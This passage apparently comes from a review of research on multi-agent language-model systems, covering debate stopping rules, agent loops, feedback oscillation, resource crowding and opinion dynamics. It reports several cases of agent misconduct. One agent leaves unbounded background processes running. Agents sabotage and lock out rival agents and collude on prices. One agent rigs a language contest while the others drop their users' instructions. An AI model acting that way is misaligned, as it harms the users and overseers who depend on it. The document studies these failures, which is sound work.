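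The method also depends on agents recognising wrong answers. If the scoring model takes a persuasive wrong answer to be right, it keeps that answer and may discard the correction. The scoring also adds model calls. Seven agents that exchange answers for three rounds need 49 calls, compared with seven if each answers once.

### Telling a passing agreement from a lasting one

A builder can guarantee that a debate ends by fixing the number of rounds, but the right number depends on the problem. In tests by Ruan and colleagues, three commercial models took an average of 2.0 rounds to converge on grade-school maths and 4.1 on much harder problems from the AIME competition. Stopping as soon as a majority agrees lets the number of rounds vary with the problem, but that majority might have changed in the next round. In one of their examples, three agents answer 17, 17 and 13. After reading the others'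 reasoning, the first agent finds its mistake and switches to 13, which becomes the majority answer.

The Aegean system stops only when at least α agents have given the same answer for β rounds in a row. With both set to 2, the round with a majority for 17 counts as one. When the majority moves to 13, the count restarts at one, and if 13 still has two votes in the third round, Aegean returns 13.

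Waiting for the second round raised accuracy on the grade-school problems from 85% (β = 1) to about 98% (β = 2). Higher values of β did not improve accuracy further, and the time per problem rose from 4.8 seconds at β = 1 to 9.7 at β = 4. Ruan and colleagues also varied α with five models on olympiad problems. Accuracy was almost zero when one answer was enough, and about 43% whether three, four or all five models had to agree. Requiring unanimity instead of a majority took 26% longer.

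Aegean also saves time because it cancels the slowest agents once enough others agree. On AIME, the slowest model in a round took an average of 371 seconds and the fastest took six. Compared with a debate of fixed length, Aegean used less than a quarter as much text per grade-school problem. It used only 12% less on the olympiad problems, where the agents needed the rounds. Aegean was slightly less accurate on both, scoring 97% against 98% on the grade-school problems and 47% against 49.5% on the olympiad problems.

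Ruan and colleagues call the system's safety provable, but their proof assumes that an agent that reads several solutions will produce one at least as good as the best of them. This assumption rules out conformity to a worse answer, and their own test doesn't support it. On AIME, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 3% to 54% after it read solutions by DeepSeek-R1, but it would have reached at least 70%, DeepSeek-R1's own accuracy, if it had always matched the better solution.

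The value of a second round depends on the task. *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026) had agents debate whether documents were relevant to a search. Of 651 cases in which the agents agreed in the first round, they still agreed on 628 in the second and 625 in the fifth. About 5% of the agreements were spurious, and further rounds did not reduce that share. Beyond the second round, debate pushed unclear cases toward a wrong verdict of "irrelevant". An agreement can thus last without being right, so testing whether it persists will not reveal that a locked majority is wrong.

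Unanimous groups can also be wrong. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) found that stopping as soon as all agents agreed ended debates after an average of 1.36 to 1.81 rounds, depending on the subject, but left groups committed to any wrong answers they had agreed on. The paper attributes this to social reinforcement. However, in the subject with the 1.36 average, at least 64% of debates must have ended in round one. If the agents had not read one another's answers by then, any mistake they shared in those debates came from their training rather than the discussion. The paper proposes a stricter stopping rule that settles fewer questions and gets more of them right, which again trades liveness for safety.

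*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) borrows a statistical test used to decide when to end clinical trials early. A separate model scores how much the agents agree, and the debate stops once the scores provide enough evidence. The paper assumes that this model scores agreement reliably, and even accurate scores would measure only whether the agents agree, not whether they are right.

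### Conversations that do not end

Stopping rules for debates are designed for questions that have answers. Agents that run all day as assistants often have no such question to settle, and a request to keep talking has no natural end. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tried to produce endless loops with two assistants, Ash and Flux, which had email, memory and control of their own virtual machines.

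One researcher asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash stopped after about three minutes, which was reasonable. The researcher then asked it to write the time of its last check into a file and to watch that same file for changes. Ash started two background programs to do this, neither of which had a condition for stopping, then reported that the setup was complete and moved on.

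When Ash and Flux compared notes on their projects, Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself. It began posting its source code to compare itself with its supposed twin. Ash identified the mistake but did nothing about it, and the confusion lasted about six minutes.

Finally, the researcher told both agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The agents did this for about an hour, designed a protocol for coordinating agents, and then ended the exchange themselves. The February preprint of *Agents of Chaos* says the exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, but the later web version links to the logs and is probably more accurate. In both versions, the agents were following the researcher's instruction. The fault was that the instruction had no end point, and the researcher did not own the agents or pay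 for their computing.

People can also mistake an exchange between agents for a loop. The researchers designed these tests after the agents' owner saw two agents replying to each other and shut Flux down. It turned out that a person had been prompting the two agents every few messages.

Some loops are built into the software. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) define an infinite agentic loop as a feedback path that keeps triggering model calls, tools or other agents without an effective limit. They wrote a program that looks for such paths in source code and ran it on 6,549 agent projects. It flagged 74 cases, and manual review confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects. That is fewer than 1% of the projects, but the program only finds loops that are visible in the code, so it would miss, for example, two agents that keep thanking each other endlessly.

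The common toolkits for building agents include limits on the number of turns, but Hou and colleagues found that developers leave them out, set them badly or put them in the wrong place. In one project, a function calls a model and, whenever the model's output requests a web search, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. Only the model's output can end this loop. The rest of the program treats the whole series as a single model call, so a limit on the agent's turns might never count the repeats. As the loop continues, the conversation gets longer, each call costs more, and any outside service it uses keeps receiving the same requests.

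A limit on turns also can't distinguish a slow conversation from a stuck one. *Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes* (Liss, Desmond and Gil Gallego, 2026) looked for lack of progress instead. In its simulation of a financial company's website, one agent tried to get a visitor, played by another agent, to contact an adviser. The visitor reported a number for how strongly it resisted. In what the paper calls a stagnant loop, this number neither rises nor falls, and the conversation stays polite but makes no progress.

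Their system changes its approach or ends the conversation when resistance has stayed the same for three turns. It also borrows a method from engineering that adds up the distance from a target over time. If the target is 0.15 and resistance over four turns is 0.55, 0.52, 0.50 and 0.49, the gap on the fourth turn is 0.34 and hardly changing, but the four gaps add up to 1.46. This total keeps growing, so the system pushes harder the longer the stall lasts.

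The idea is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. The push works by limiting which resistance scores the simulated visitor may report next, which can't be done with a real customer. Under the paper's formula, the limits for a stalled conversation allow resistance to stay the same or rise, but not to fall, so it's unclear how they would end the stall. The rule treated any change below 0.3 per turn as no change, and the system ended one conversation as a dead end even though resistance had climbed from 0.18 to 0.62. Liss and colleagues don't report how often stagnant loops occurred.

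A stall is not always a fault. A visitor who keeps declining to speak to an adviser may not want one, and reviewers who remain split may have good reasons on both sides. Whoever sets a limit should therefore also decide what happens when the group reaches it. For the payment code, the safe default is to leave the change unmerged and pass both arguments to a person. For a group deciding whether to shut down an overheating machine, waiting is dangerous, so the machine should switch off unless the agents agree in time to keep it running.

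## Feedback, overload and conflict over shared resources

Agents that share an environment can destabilise one another without exchanging messages, because each reacts to changes the others made. The group can then swing back and forth even though the agents don't disagree.

### How small corrections add up

Suppose a company needs 100 more servers than it has running, and n agents watch the pool. In every round, each agent reads the gap and corrects a fraction k of it, starting servers if there are too few and shutting some down if there are too many. They all act at the same moment, so together they correct nk times the gap. If the gap is g in one round, in the next it is

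g − nkg = (1 − nk)g

The group therefore multiplies the gap by 1 − nk every round. The table shows the results for k = 0.1. A negative gap means too many servers.

| Agents | Multiplier | Gap after one, two, three and four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90, 81, 73, 66 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 50, 25, 12.5, 6.3 |
| 15 | −0.5 | −50, 25, −12.5, 6.3 |
| 20 | −1 | −100, 100, −100, 100 |
| 25 | −1.5 | −150, 225, −338, 506 |

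Tested alone, the agent looks cautious, perhaps too cautious. With five such agents, the number of servers settles quickly, and with 15 it overshoots but still settles. With 20, it swings forever between 100 too few and 100 too many, and with 25, each error is larger than the last. The gap shrinks only if nk, the number of agents times the fraction of the gap each one corrects, is below 2. In practice the swings would eventually hit a limit, since a company can't run fewer than zero servers.

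Delay makes this worse. If the agents read a report that is one round old, the next gap is the current one minus nk times the previous one. Ten agents would close the gap in a single round with a fresh report. With the old report, if the gap has been 100 for two rounds, it goes 0, −100, −100, 0, 100, 100, and repeats. The new limit comes from solutions that multiply by a constant λ each round, which requires λ² − λ + nk = 0. Once nk exceeds a quarter, both values of λ have size √(nk), so the swings grow when nk exceeds 1. One round of delay therefore halves the number of agents that can share the pool before the swings start to grow. Two rounds lower the limit on nk to about 0.62, or six agents.

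Identical reactions also make the problem worse. In general, the multiplier is 1 minus the sum of all the agents' fractions, so agents that react weakly can offset others that react too strongly. Copies of one model reading the same report react alike, so they can't offset each other in this way. The effect is greatest when agents choose between options, such as which server to use, because an agent can't move only partway from one to another.

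Agents overshoot less when they act at different times. If 25 agents take turns and each reads the current gap before reducing it by 10%, one full cycle leaves 0.9²⁵, or about 7%, of the gap, with no overshoot. This works only with fresh readings, since agents that take turns but all use the same old reading overcorrect as much as if they had acted together. Random timing also helps, and it needs no schedule. If each of the 25 agents acts in a random half of the rounds, the gap is multiplied by an average of −0.25 per round, instead of −1.5 when all of them act every round.

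Having a single controller decide the whole correction removes the dependence on n. The controller still has to keep track of corrections it has ordered but that don't yet appear in the report, and the pool now depends on that one component.

### Fifty drivers and two roads

Language-model agents can produce swings like those of the 20 agents in the table. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini choose between two identical roads every day. A road took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of agents using it, so an even split took 60 minutes. Each agent knew which road it had taken and its travel time on each of the previous five days.

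In one run, the agents split 29 to 21 between two roads on the second day. All 29 on the slower road then switched and 19 of the other 21 stayed, which put 48 on the same road. From then on, nearly everyone switched every day. In a typical run out of ten like this, the average trip took 96 minutes.

A daily report of both travel times cut the average travel time to 71 minutes, and a tip naming the less crowded road cut it to 64. But adding a warning that many drivers would see the tip and switch raised the average to 95 minutes. About 96% of the agents stayed on one road for all 100 rounds, although any one of them could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. The group stopped swinging between the roads only because nearly all the agents expected the others to take the emptier road and so avoided it. Asking agents to anticipate one another doesn't spread them out if they all make the same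 prediction.

Giving agents different information did help. In groups of 20, agents averaged 65 minutes when five received the warning and the rest received the travel times, compared with 95 minutes when all 20 received the warning. Groups of 20 people averaged 62 minutes with the same warning, probably because some habitually followed it and others habitually went against it. When five people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided, and averaged 44 minutes while the agents averaged 80.

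How far a group freezes depends on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also shifted toward avoiding the tipped road, but never locked onto one road. Reasoning kept GPT-5.4 mini from freezing, but GPT-6 Luna froze with reasoning on, even without the warning. Every prompt asked the agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged the second-guessing.

The format of the information agents receive can matter as much as its content. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), agents moved around a circle after reading the others' relative positions. GPT agents synchronized when they read numerical summaries but not when they read histograms. Claude agents did the reverse at the stronger of two settings for the pull between agents.

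### Crowding onto the server that works

Accurate information about demand can slow agents down by sending them all to the same resource. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 16 GPT-6 Luna agents each had one job to run on either of two servers. Server A could take six jobs per round and server B could take two. When the agents could see how many requests each server had received, all 16 chose A, the ten that A rejected all switched to B, and the eight that remained all went back to A. This happened in all 12 groups. Without the counts, rejected agents mostly tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner.

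In the main experiment, server A failed and recovered, but a delayed status report still listed it as down. The researchers arranged for one agent to succeed at A and told the nine agents that still had jobs. With one round left, a good split between the servers would have finished eight jobs. Four of the five models tested sent all or nearly all their requests to A, which could finish only six. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favored the smaller server and finished an average of 4.9 jobs. If each agent had independently chosen A with the best possible probability, about 74%, the average would have been 7.4.

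Ezaki and colleagues tested whether identical inputs caused the crowding by giving every agent a number without saying what it was for. Groups of nine GPT-6.1 Sol agents finished 7.25 jobs when their numbers differed, 6.0 when they had no numbers, and 5.1 when they all had the same number. The agents chose A almost equally often with different numbers and with the same number (158 and 160 times out of 216), so the gain came entirely from the differences within each group. Gemini agents improved in a similar way, but Claude Haiku 5.5 agents spread out only when given a rule for using the numbers. Telling agents how many others were competing did not stop the crowding.

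Random numbers can't reliably produce the ideal split, because too many agents sometimes draw the same side. Ezaki and colleagues therefore suggest, but haven't tested, a coordinator that sees every job, assigns each to a server and updates the remaining capacity as it goes. A coordinator that relied on the delayed status report would leave A idle, so it would also have to send an occasional job to a server listed as down.

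Crowding does no harm when there is enough capacity. Sending everything to A was harmless with only six jobs left, or with one more round to go. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) identifies capacity per agent as the deciding factor. In groups of seven tiny models, diversity and learning increased overloads when fewer than about half of the agents could use a resource at once, and reduced them when more could. But the simple baseline was a set of coin flips whose odds already matched the capacity. Its good performance under scarcity may reflect the value of knowing the capacity more than any harm from intelligence.

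### Random timing and fixed orders

The dining philosophers problem is a classic test of how agents share resources. Agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and an agent needs the forks on both sides to eat. If all of them pick up their left fork at once, each waits forever for the right one, a situation called deadlock.

In *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026), where each agent needs two shared forks to eat, five Gemini 2.5 Flash agents acting simultaneously deadlocked in 90% of runs, compared with 13% for agents that moved at random. Prompting the agents to vary the timing of their moves eliminated deadlock in all 20 runs. A rule that made some agents reach for the left fork first and others for the right also eliminated it. The group ate more than twice as many meals under this rule as with varied timing, which avoids collisions partly by making agents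 wait. One round of messages before each move hardly helped, but three rounds did.

Having the agents act one at a time, which removes collisions, also prevented deadlock for Gemini. But Claude Opus 4.5 still stalled in 60% of runs because its agents kept choosing to wait.

### Anthropic's experiments with similar agents

Copies of one model tend to share errors, and they also make similar choices when there is no single right answer. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives examples from groups of its Claude models. When 30 agents began building a game at the same time, 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code. In several runs, agents free to write about anything gave their first stories the same title. In a repeated game that rewarded cooperation but gave each player an incentive to betray the others, all the agents adopted the same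 strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment.

This similarity can overload a shared system. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times per second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this competitive resource overreach. Each request makes sense for the agent that sends it, but together the requests exceed the system's capacity. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on rules, though it expects the results to depend on the prompts and the model. A cap on requests per agent would not require the agents to cooperate.

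Similar agents can also coordinate too well when they sell in a market. Three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale price, each aiming to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they used the public listings to match one another's prices to the penny. The explicit agreements are clearly collusion. The matching prices are weaker evidence, because sellers with equal costs would also charge the same price under full competition, so the important measure is how far the matched price stayed above cost.

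Agents had more trouble when they depended on one another's work. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes to the code and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but few were merged into the shared version because the changes often conflicted and the agents abandoned them. The newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes by working mainly on their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of its work. Assigning roles or naming one agent chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

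A search for security flaws went better, because one agent missing a flaw did not spoil another's work. A group of 45 Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents working separately in assigned parts of the code found 21 using 6.5 million tokens. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the assigned parts. Within those parts, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so a builder might want to use both.

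### Whom to believe

Agents often know the state of a shared environment only from other agents' reports. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted accurate reports, but nobody told the agent that a source might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 stayed right about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

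In a second test, groups of four agents chose between two options, for example in hiring. The facts they all shared favoured the worse option, while facts known only to single agents showed that the other was better. After discussion, Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of other models did so only 17–36% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. The agents either didn't share the facts that only they knew or didn't give those facts enough weight.

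Anthropic argues that simply making agents more or less trusting would improve one result and worsen the other. A more suspicious agent would catch the liar but might dismiss the one colleague with the decisive fact. Still, Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so a model can improve at one without getting worse at the other.

### Selfish strategies that spread

The drivers would all have gained from an even split. In a social dilemma, everyone would also gain from a common plan, but each agent can do better still by breaking it. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, tested such dilemmas in groups of 4 to 256 agents. They asked each model to describe a strategy in words and then write it as code that played the game. This avoided a model call for every move and would let a developer inspect a strategy before using it.

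Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote 9,216 strategies for three games of 20 rounds. Half of the prompts were for strategies that served the group, using words such as "altruistic", and half were for selfish ones. The agents could not communicate and saw only how many others had cooperated.

In the public goods game, each agent either keeps or contributes one unit, and the game doubles the contributions and divides them equally. A contributor gets back half of its own unit in a group of four but only 3% in a group of 64. In the collective risk game, everyone receives two units in any round when at least half the group contributes.

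The third game, a common pool, has its own feedback. Agents take either a modest share or a double share of a stock that regrows. If all take the modest share, the stock recovers fully. If all take double, they empty it in one round and it never comes back. Let x be the stock as a fraction of its maximum and c the share of agents showing restraint. The rules then make the next stock

1.5cx − ½(cx)²

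If c stays constant, the stock survives only when c is above two thirds. The stock settles at 62.5% of its maximum with 80% restraint and declines to zero with 60%.

When Willis and colleagues mixed selfish and group-minded strategies from a single model, welfare fell as the selfish share became large, though results differed between models. Gemini's selfish strategies often started by cooperating, so public goods groups did fairly well even when every member was selfish. In the common pool, Gemini did well in groups of four whatever the mixture, but in groups of 64, even its group-minded strategies reached only half of the possible welfare.

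The researchers then simulated 512 users who each picked a model and an attitude. After every generation, each user compared results with another user chosen at random and was more likely to copy that user's choice if that choice had earned more. The table shows the most common choices after 2,000 generations. Welfare runs from 0% for the worst possible total to 100% for the best.

| Game | Most common in groups of 4 | Welfare | Most common in groups of 64 | Welfare |
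|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Gemini selfish 27%, Claude selfish 24% | 65% | GPT selfish 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | GPT selfish 38%, Claude selfish 31% | 57% | GPT selfish 80% | 23% |
| Common pool | Gemini collective 43%, Gemini selfish 41% | 91% | Claude selfish 38%, GPT selfish 29% | 15% |

Under the rules of the collective risk game, a group of 64 in which nobody ever contributed would score 24%, so the 23% score is not evidence of partial success.

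Small groups protect cooperation partly by chance. If half of the users choose group-minded strategies, on average one in 16 groups of four will consist entirely of agents with those strategies, and their high earnings will attract imitators. A group of 64 almost never does, so its selfish agents nearly always have someone to exploit. The same pattern appeared when the researchers changed how strongly users favoured the better earners. However, real users might not see one another's results, and might stay with a product for other reasons. The strategies were also fixed in advance, so agents could not reconsider them as the stock ran out.

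### Three agents with incompatible instructions

In Anthropic's remaining experiment, dividing capacity could not have resolved the conflict between the agents. Three copies of one Claude model each had to move the same server program to a different programming language, and at first none of them knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model, giving the agents four hours in each episode.

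Agents on every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, and the attacks grew more aggressive and better disguised. Some episodes ended when one agent locked the others out. Others ended when all but one agent gave up, and this passivity did less damage than persistence. Others ended in a truce, in which the agents recognised that their instructions conflicted and agreed on how to stop. Many of these agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a person to intervene.

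With Mythos 5, 98% of the episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled within two hours. But agents on the Mythos models often locked the others out before agreeing to a truce. Anthropic warns that more capable models can take forceful action faster.

A truce did not always serve the users. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which programming language performed best. The agent assigned to Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. When it won, the other two abandoned their instructions and the conflict ended, although no user had agreed to let a contest decide the language.

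A builder can tell this kind of conflict from ordinary instability by asking whether a single agent with full control could satisfy everyone's instructions. Such an agent could split the drivers evenly between the roads, so their goals are compatible and better timing or allocation will help. But no agent could make one program run only in Rust and only in another language. Running the three agents at different times would let each undo the previous one's work, and a central controller would have no basis for choosing a language. Somebody with authority over all three tasks has to withdraw two of the instructions.

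## Predicting a group's behaviour from tests of one or two agents

In the server example, the fraction of the gap that one agent corrects was enough to predict whether a group of copies would settle. Several researchers hope to predict a group's opinions and decisions in the same way, by measuring how one agent responds to others and then calculating what many agents will do.

Language models suit this approach better than people do because an experimenter can put the same agent in the same situation as often as needed and change one detail at a time (Baumann and Starnini, 2026, *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*).

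### Measuring a response curve

A builder can measure an agent's response curve, P(m), by following the method of De Marzo and colleagues.

The builder first shows one agent lists of invented peers, a chosen share of whom hold option A. For a planned group of 50, each list has 49 peers. Each query uses new random names and a new order. The test should use the planned system's model, wording and settings, because changing the wording shifts the curve.

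The next step is to fit the majority force β and the bias h. The formula for P(m) can be rewritten as

ln[P/(1 − P)] = 2βm + 2βh

The left side is the log odds of choosing A, and the right side is a straight line in m. β is half the line's slope, and h is the intercept divided by the slope. Any statistics package can fit this line with logistic regression.

The builder then checks whether h is within the metastable limit derived earlier (about 0.27 when β is 2) and confirms the result with a few full runs that start on the side the agents lean against.

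If the builder makes 100 queries at each of 11 values of m from −1 to 1, the curve takes 1,100 queries. A full run in which 50 agents each update 20 times takes about as many (1,000), but the curve covers every starting point instead of only one.

But 1,100 queries may be too few when h is close to the limit. The table shows how often sampling error alone would put an agent with β = 2 on the wrong side of the limit. These figures are calculated on the assumption that the formula is exactly right.

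| Queries at each value of m | Total queries | Wrong side if h = 0.20 | Wrong side if h = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 220 | 20% | 42% |
| 100 | 1,100 | 3% | 32% |
| 2,000 | 22,000 | under 0.1% | 2% |

Close to the limit, full runs are a better use of the budget than more queries, because full runs also show how long a small group stays stuck.

### One curve is not enough for a network

De Marzo and colleagues let every agent see every other, but in many systems some agents follow three others and some follow a hundred. Baumann and Starnini tested whether one curve still predicts the group's behaviour in that case. They simulated networks of 1,000 agents running on a small Mistral model. Each agent read how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post, then decided whether to share it too.

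An agent's probability of sharing a post depended on more than the proportion of its contacts who had shared it. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had shared it, the probability was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. The researchers therefore measured the response separately for 147 different numbers of contacts, with 200 queries for each combination.

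They also had to allow for repeated decisions, because an agent decides again whenever another contact shares the post. Suppose an agent that hasn't yet shared has a 10% chance of doing so after the first contact shares, 20% after the second and 30% after the third. The chance that it has shared after all three decisions is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, compared with the 30% that a single query with three sharing contacts would give.

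With these corrections, the single-agent measurements closely predicted how far posts spread in the full simulations and how many initial sharers a post needed to take off. A single averaged curve did not predict these closely. In the network where a few agents had very many contacts, it predicted that a post would take off from almost no initial sharers, when the post needed 4–13% of the agents. Agents with ten or more contacts made up 11% of that network but contributed 94% of the average, and they were the easiest to persuade. For a post about gun rights in a sparse network, the averaged curve made the opposite error and failed to predict a large cascade.

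Baumann and Starnini acknowledge that the good match is not very impressive. Their agents had no memory and saw only what the test had shown them, so a complete measurement was bound to predict the group's behaviour. Even so, two of the four posts spread slightly earlier than predicted. The study is most useful for showing how a measurement fails when it leaves out something the agents respond to.

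### The coupling gain

Some opinions are a matter of degree, such as how likely a change is to break the payment system. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026) measures influence on such opinions with the coupling gain. The experimenter gives an agent an opinion between 0 and 100, tells it a neighbour's opinion and asks for its updated one, then repeats the test, changing only the neighbour's opinion. The coupling gain is the slope of the agent's answers against the neighbour's opinion. If the agent answers 44 when the neighbour is at 20 and 56 when the neighbour is at 80, the gain is 12/60, or 0.2. A gain of 0 means the agent ignores its neighbour, and a gain of 1 means its answer changes by as much as the neighbour's opinion does.

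Rewording the prompt barely changed the gain. Replacing the neighbour with an unattributed number also made little difference, which suggests that the gain measures how strongly an agent reacts to any number it reads rather than social pressure.

To predict a group's behaviour from the gain, Yang uses a standard model of opinion change by Friedkin and Johnsen. In each round, an agent's new opinion is a weighted average of its neighbours' average opinion and its own starting opinion, where the gain is the weight on the neighbours' average. If two agents start at 20 and 80 and hear only each other, the model predicts that they end up 44 points apart with a gain of 0.15, and 24 points apart with a gain of 0.43. A higher gain should therefore bring a group closer together.

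Yang tested this with groups of six agents that discussed a question in ordinary language, and the results came out backwards.

| Model | Gain with one neighbour | Pull of a group arguing in words | Final spread of opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.25 | 0.01 or less | 59–76 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 0.28 | 0.01 or less | 59–76 |
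| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.43 | 0.01 or less | 59–76 |

The two models with the lowest gains converged, and the other three stayed far apart. The form of the messages explains only part of this. DeepSeek's gain fell from 0.43 to 0.27 when its one neighbour wrote an argument instead of a number, but a group writing arguments hardly moved it. If influences were added or averaged, an agent that responds to one neighbour would also respond to several who agree.

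The third column predicted the outcome much better. Yang measured it by showing one agent a group whose written views differed from its own and recording how far the agent moved. Across 16 models, this pull correlated with the final spread at −0.70, so it accounts for about half of the variation. One model, Mixtral 8x22B, showed a strong pull but did not converge. A test of one agent can still be informative, provided the agent faces the same kind of group and message as in the real system.

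### Telling influence from answers the model already had

Yang separates the agents' influence on one another from answers the model would have given anyway by assigning the agents different starting opinions in different runs and comparing the group's final average with its starting average. If the agents average one another's opinions, a group that starts 10 points higher also ends 10 points higher, so the slope of final average against starting average is 1. The slope is 0 if the agents move to the model's own answer wherever they start.

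In between, the final average is

(1 − κ) × starting average + κ × the model's own answer

where κ measures how far the model's own answer takes over. Groups of Claude agents discussing whether the Earth is flat had a slope of about zero, so κ was close to 1. Alone, Claude rated the claim at about 2. The groups started at an average of 48, so they should have fallen by 46 points, and they fell by 46.2.

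A scale that stops at 0 could distort such a result. Yang therefore added questions with answers in the middle of the scale, such as the percentage of the Earth covered by water. Qwen groups ended near the correct 71% whether they started at 15 or 90. DeepSeek groups ended near wherever they started, so a group assigned low numbers would agree on a badly wrong answer.

Chuang and colleagues reported in 2023 that groups of agents reach consensus because models are inclined to be accurate. According to Yang, that explanation applies only to questions of settled fact, and only to some models. On debatable questions such as remote work, all four models in this comparison averaged their starting opinions.

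However, a slope of 1 would also appear if every agent ignored the others, so the experimenter must check that opinions moved closer together. And a slope near 0 doesn't rule out influence. In Yang's model, κ is the pull of each agent's own answer in each round divided by one minus the coupling gain. With a pull of 0.3, κ is 0.3 if the agents ignore one another and 0.6 if the gain is 0.5, so influence can double the effect of an answer that each agent already had.

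### Good single steps, wrong destination

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured the whole rule by which an agent updates its opinion, instead of summarising it in one slope. He tested eight small models (0.5 to 9 billion parameters) on 45 statements, split equally between true statements, popular myths and uncertain claims.

Each test was a short conversation in which the agent appeared to have already stated its confidence that a statement was true. The agent then read another participant's estimate and gave a new estimate of its own. Dhayalkar combined seven starting estimates with seven peer estimates and four ways of phrasing the peer's message. The tests, including controls with no peer, produced 73,080 measurements.

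He read the probability that each model gave to every number from 00 to 99 and took the weighted average, instead of having the model write out an answer. If a model gives "70" a probability of 0.6 and "80" a probability of 0.4, its answer counts as 74. This removes the sampling error that affects the response curve, but it requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide in full.

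Classical models of consensus treat each update as an average, and Dhayalkar tested three assumptions behind them:

- An agent's new opinion lies between its old one and its peer's. Depending on the model, 22–68% of updates fell outside that range.
- When two agents respond to each other, their average stays the same. With the real models, it moved by about 7 to 25 percentage points.
- Only the connection between agents determines how much weight a message gets. In fact, the phrasing mattered too. In simulations with Qwen2.5-7B, the final average confidence was 76% with neutral messages and 48% with assertive ones.

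The first result partly reflects changes that the models would have made without a peer. After allowing for those, the share of updates outside the range was 4–38%. The same problem affects the finding that 5–24% of updates moved away from the peer, which Dhayalkar calls active repulsion. An agent that answers 50, is shown a peer's answer of 20 and then answers 55 may raise its number whenever someone asks again. Yang found no repulsion in five much larger models.

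To compare the measured rule with averaging, Dhayalkar ran groups of 12 live agents for eight rounds. He used each method to predict the agents' opinions in one round from their actual opinions in the round before. Averaging did reasonably well, although its errors were 1.3 to 4 times as large as those of the measured rule. Over several rounds, its predictions moved toward the wrong value. When Qwen2.5-3B agents discussed a false claim, their confidence in it fell, but averaging predicted a rise toward the group's starting average.

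Small errors add up to large ones here because they are all in the same direction. Suppose a group's mean starts at 50 and falls by 3 points each round. A prediction based on averaging keeps the mean at 50, so after one round it is only 3 points too high, which is easy to overlook. After eight rounds the real mean is 26, and the prediction is 24 points too high.

Drift can also lead a group to believe something false. In simulations with 10,000 agents following the measured rules, four of the eight models usually ended up confident in false claims. A model's average drift didn't reliably predict whether this would happen. On average, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B drifted slightly downward on false claims, yet 83% and 88% of their simulated runs ended in belief. One likely reason is that the average gives equal weight to 15 myths and all starting positions, while the simulations used only two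 of the myths and a group spends most of its time in a few positions.

The paper's title overstates the evidence. It is based on the finding that the network's connectivity explained almost none of the variation in the final average. Classical theory uses connectivity mainly to predict how fast a group agrees, so this is a weak test of whether networks matter. Each simulated agent also heard from only one random neighbour per round. In the sharing experiment by Baumann and Starnini, where agents saw a count of all their contacts, the network changed the outcome a great deal.

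### When layers of agents amplify a signal

Large groups often work in layers, because one agent can't read hundreds of reports. In *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) calculate whether such a structure strengthens a weak signal or loses it. In their model, each agent at the bottom votes on a yes-or-no question. Every agent above takes the majority of the b votes it receives and passes the result up.

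An agent's advantage is the share of its answers that are right minus the share that are wrong. An agent that is right 52.5% of the time has an advantage of 0.05, and guessing gives zero. Each layer multiplies a small advantage by

α = γ[ρ + (1 − ρ)f′(0)]

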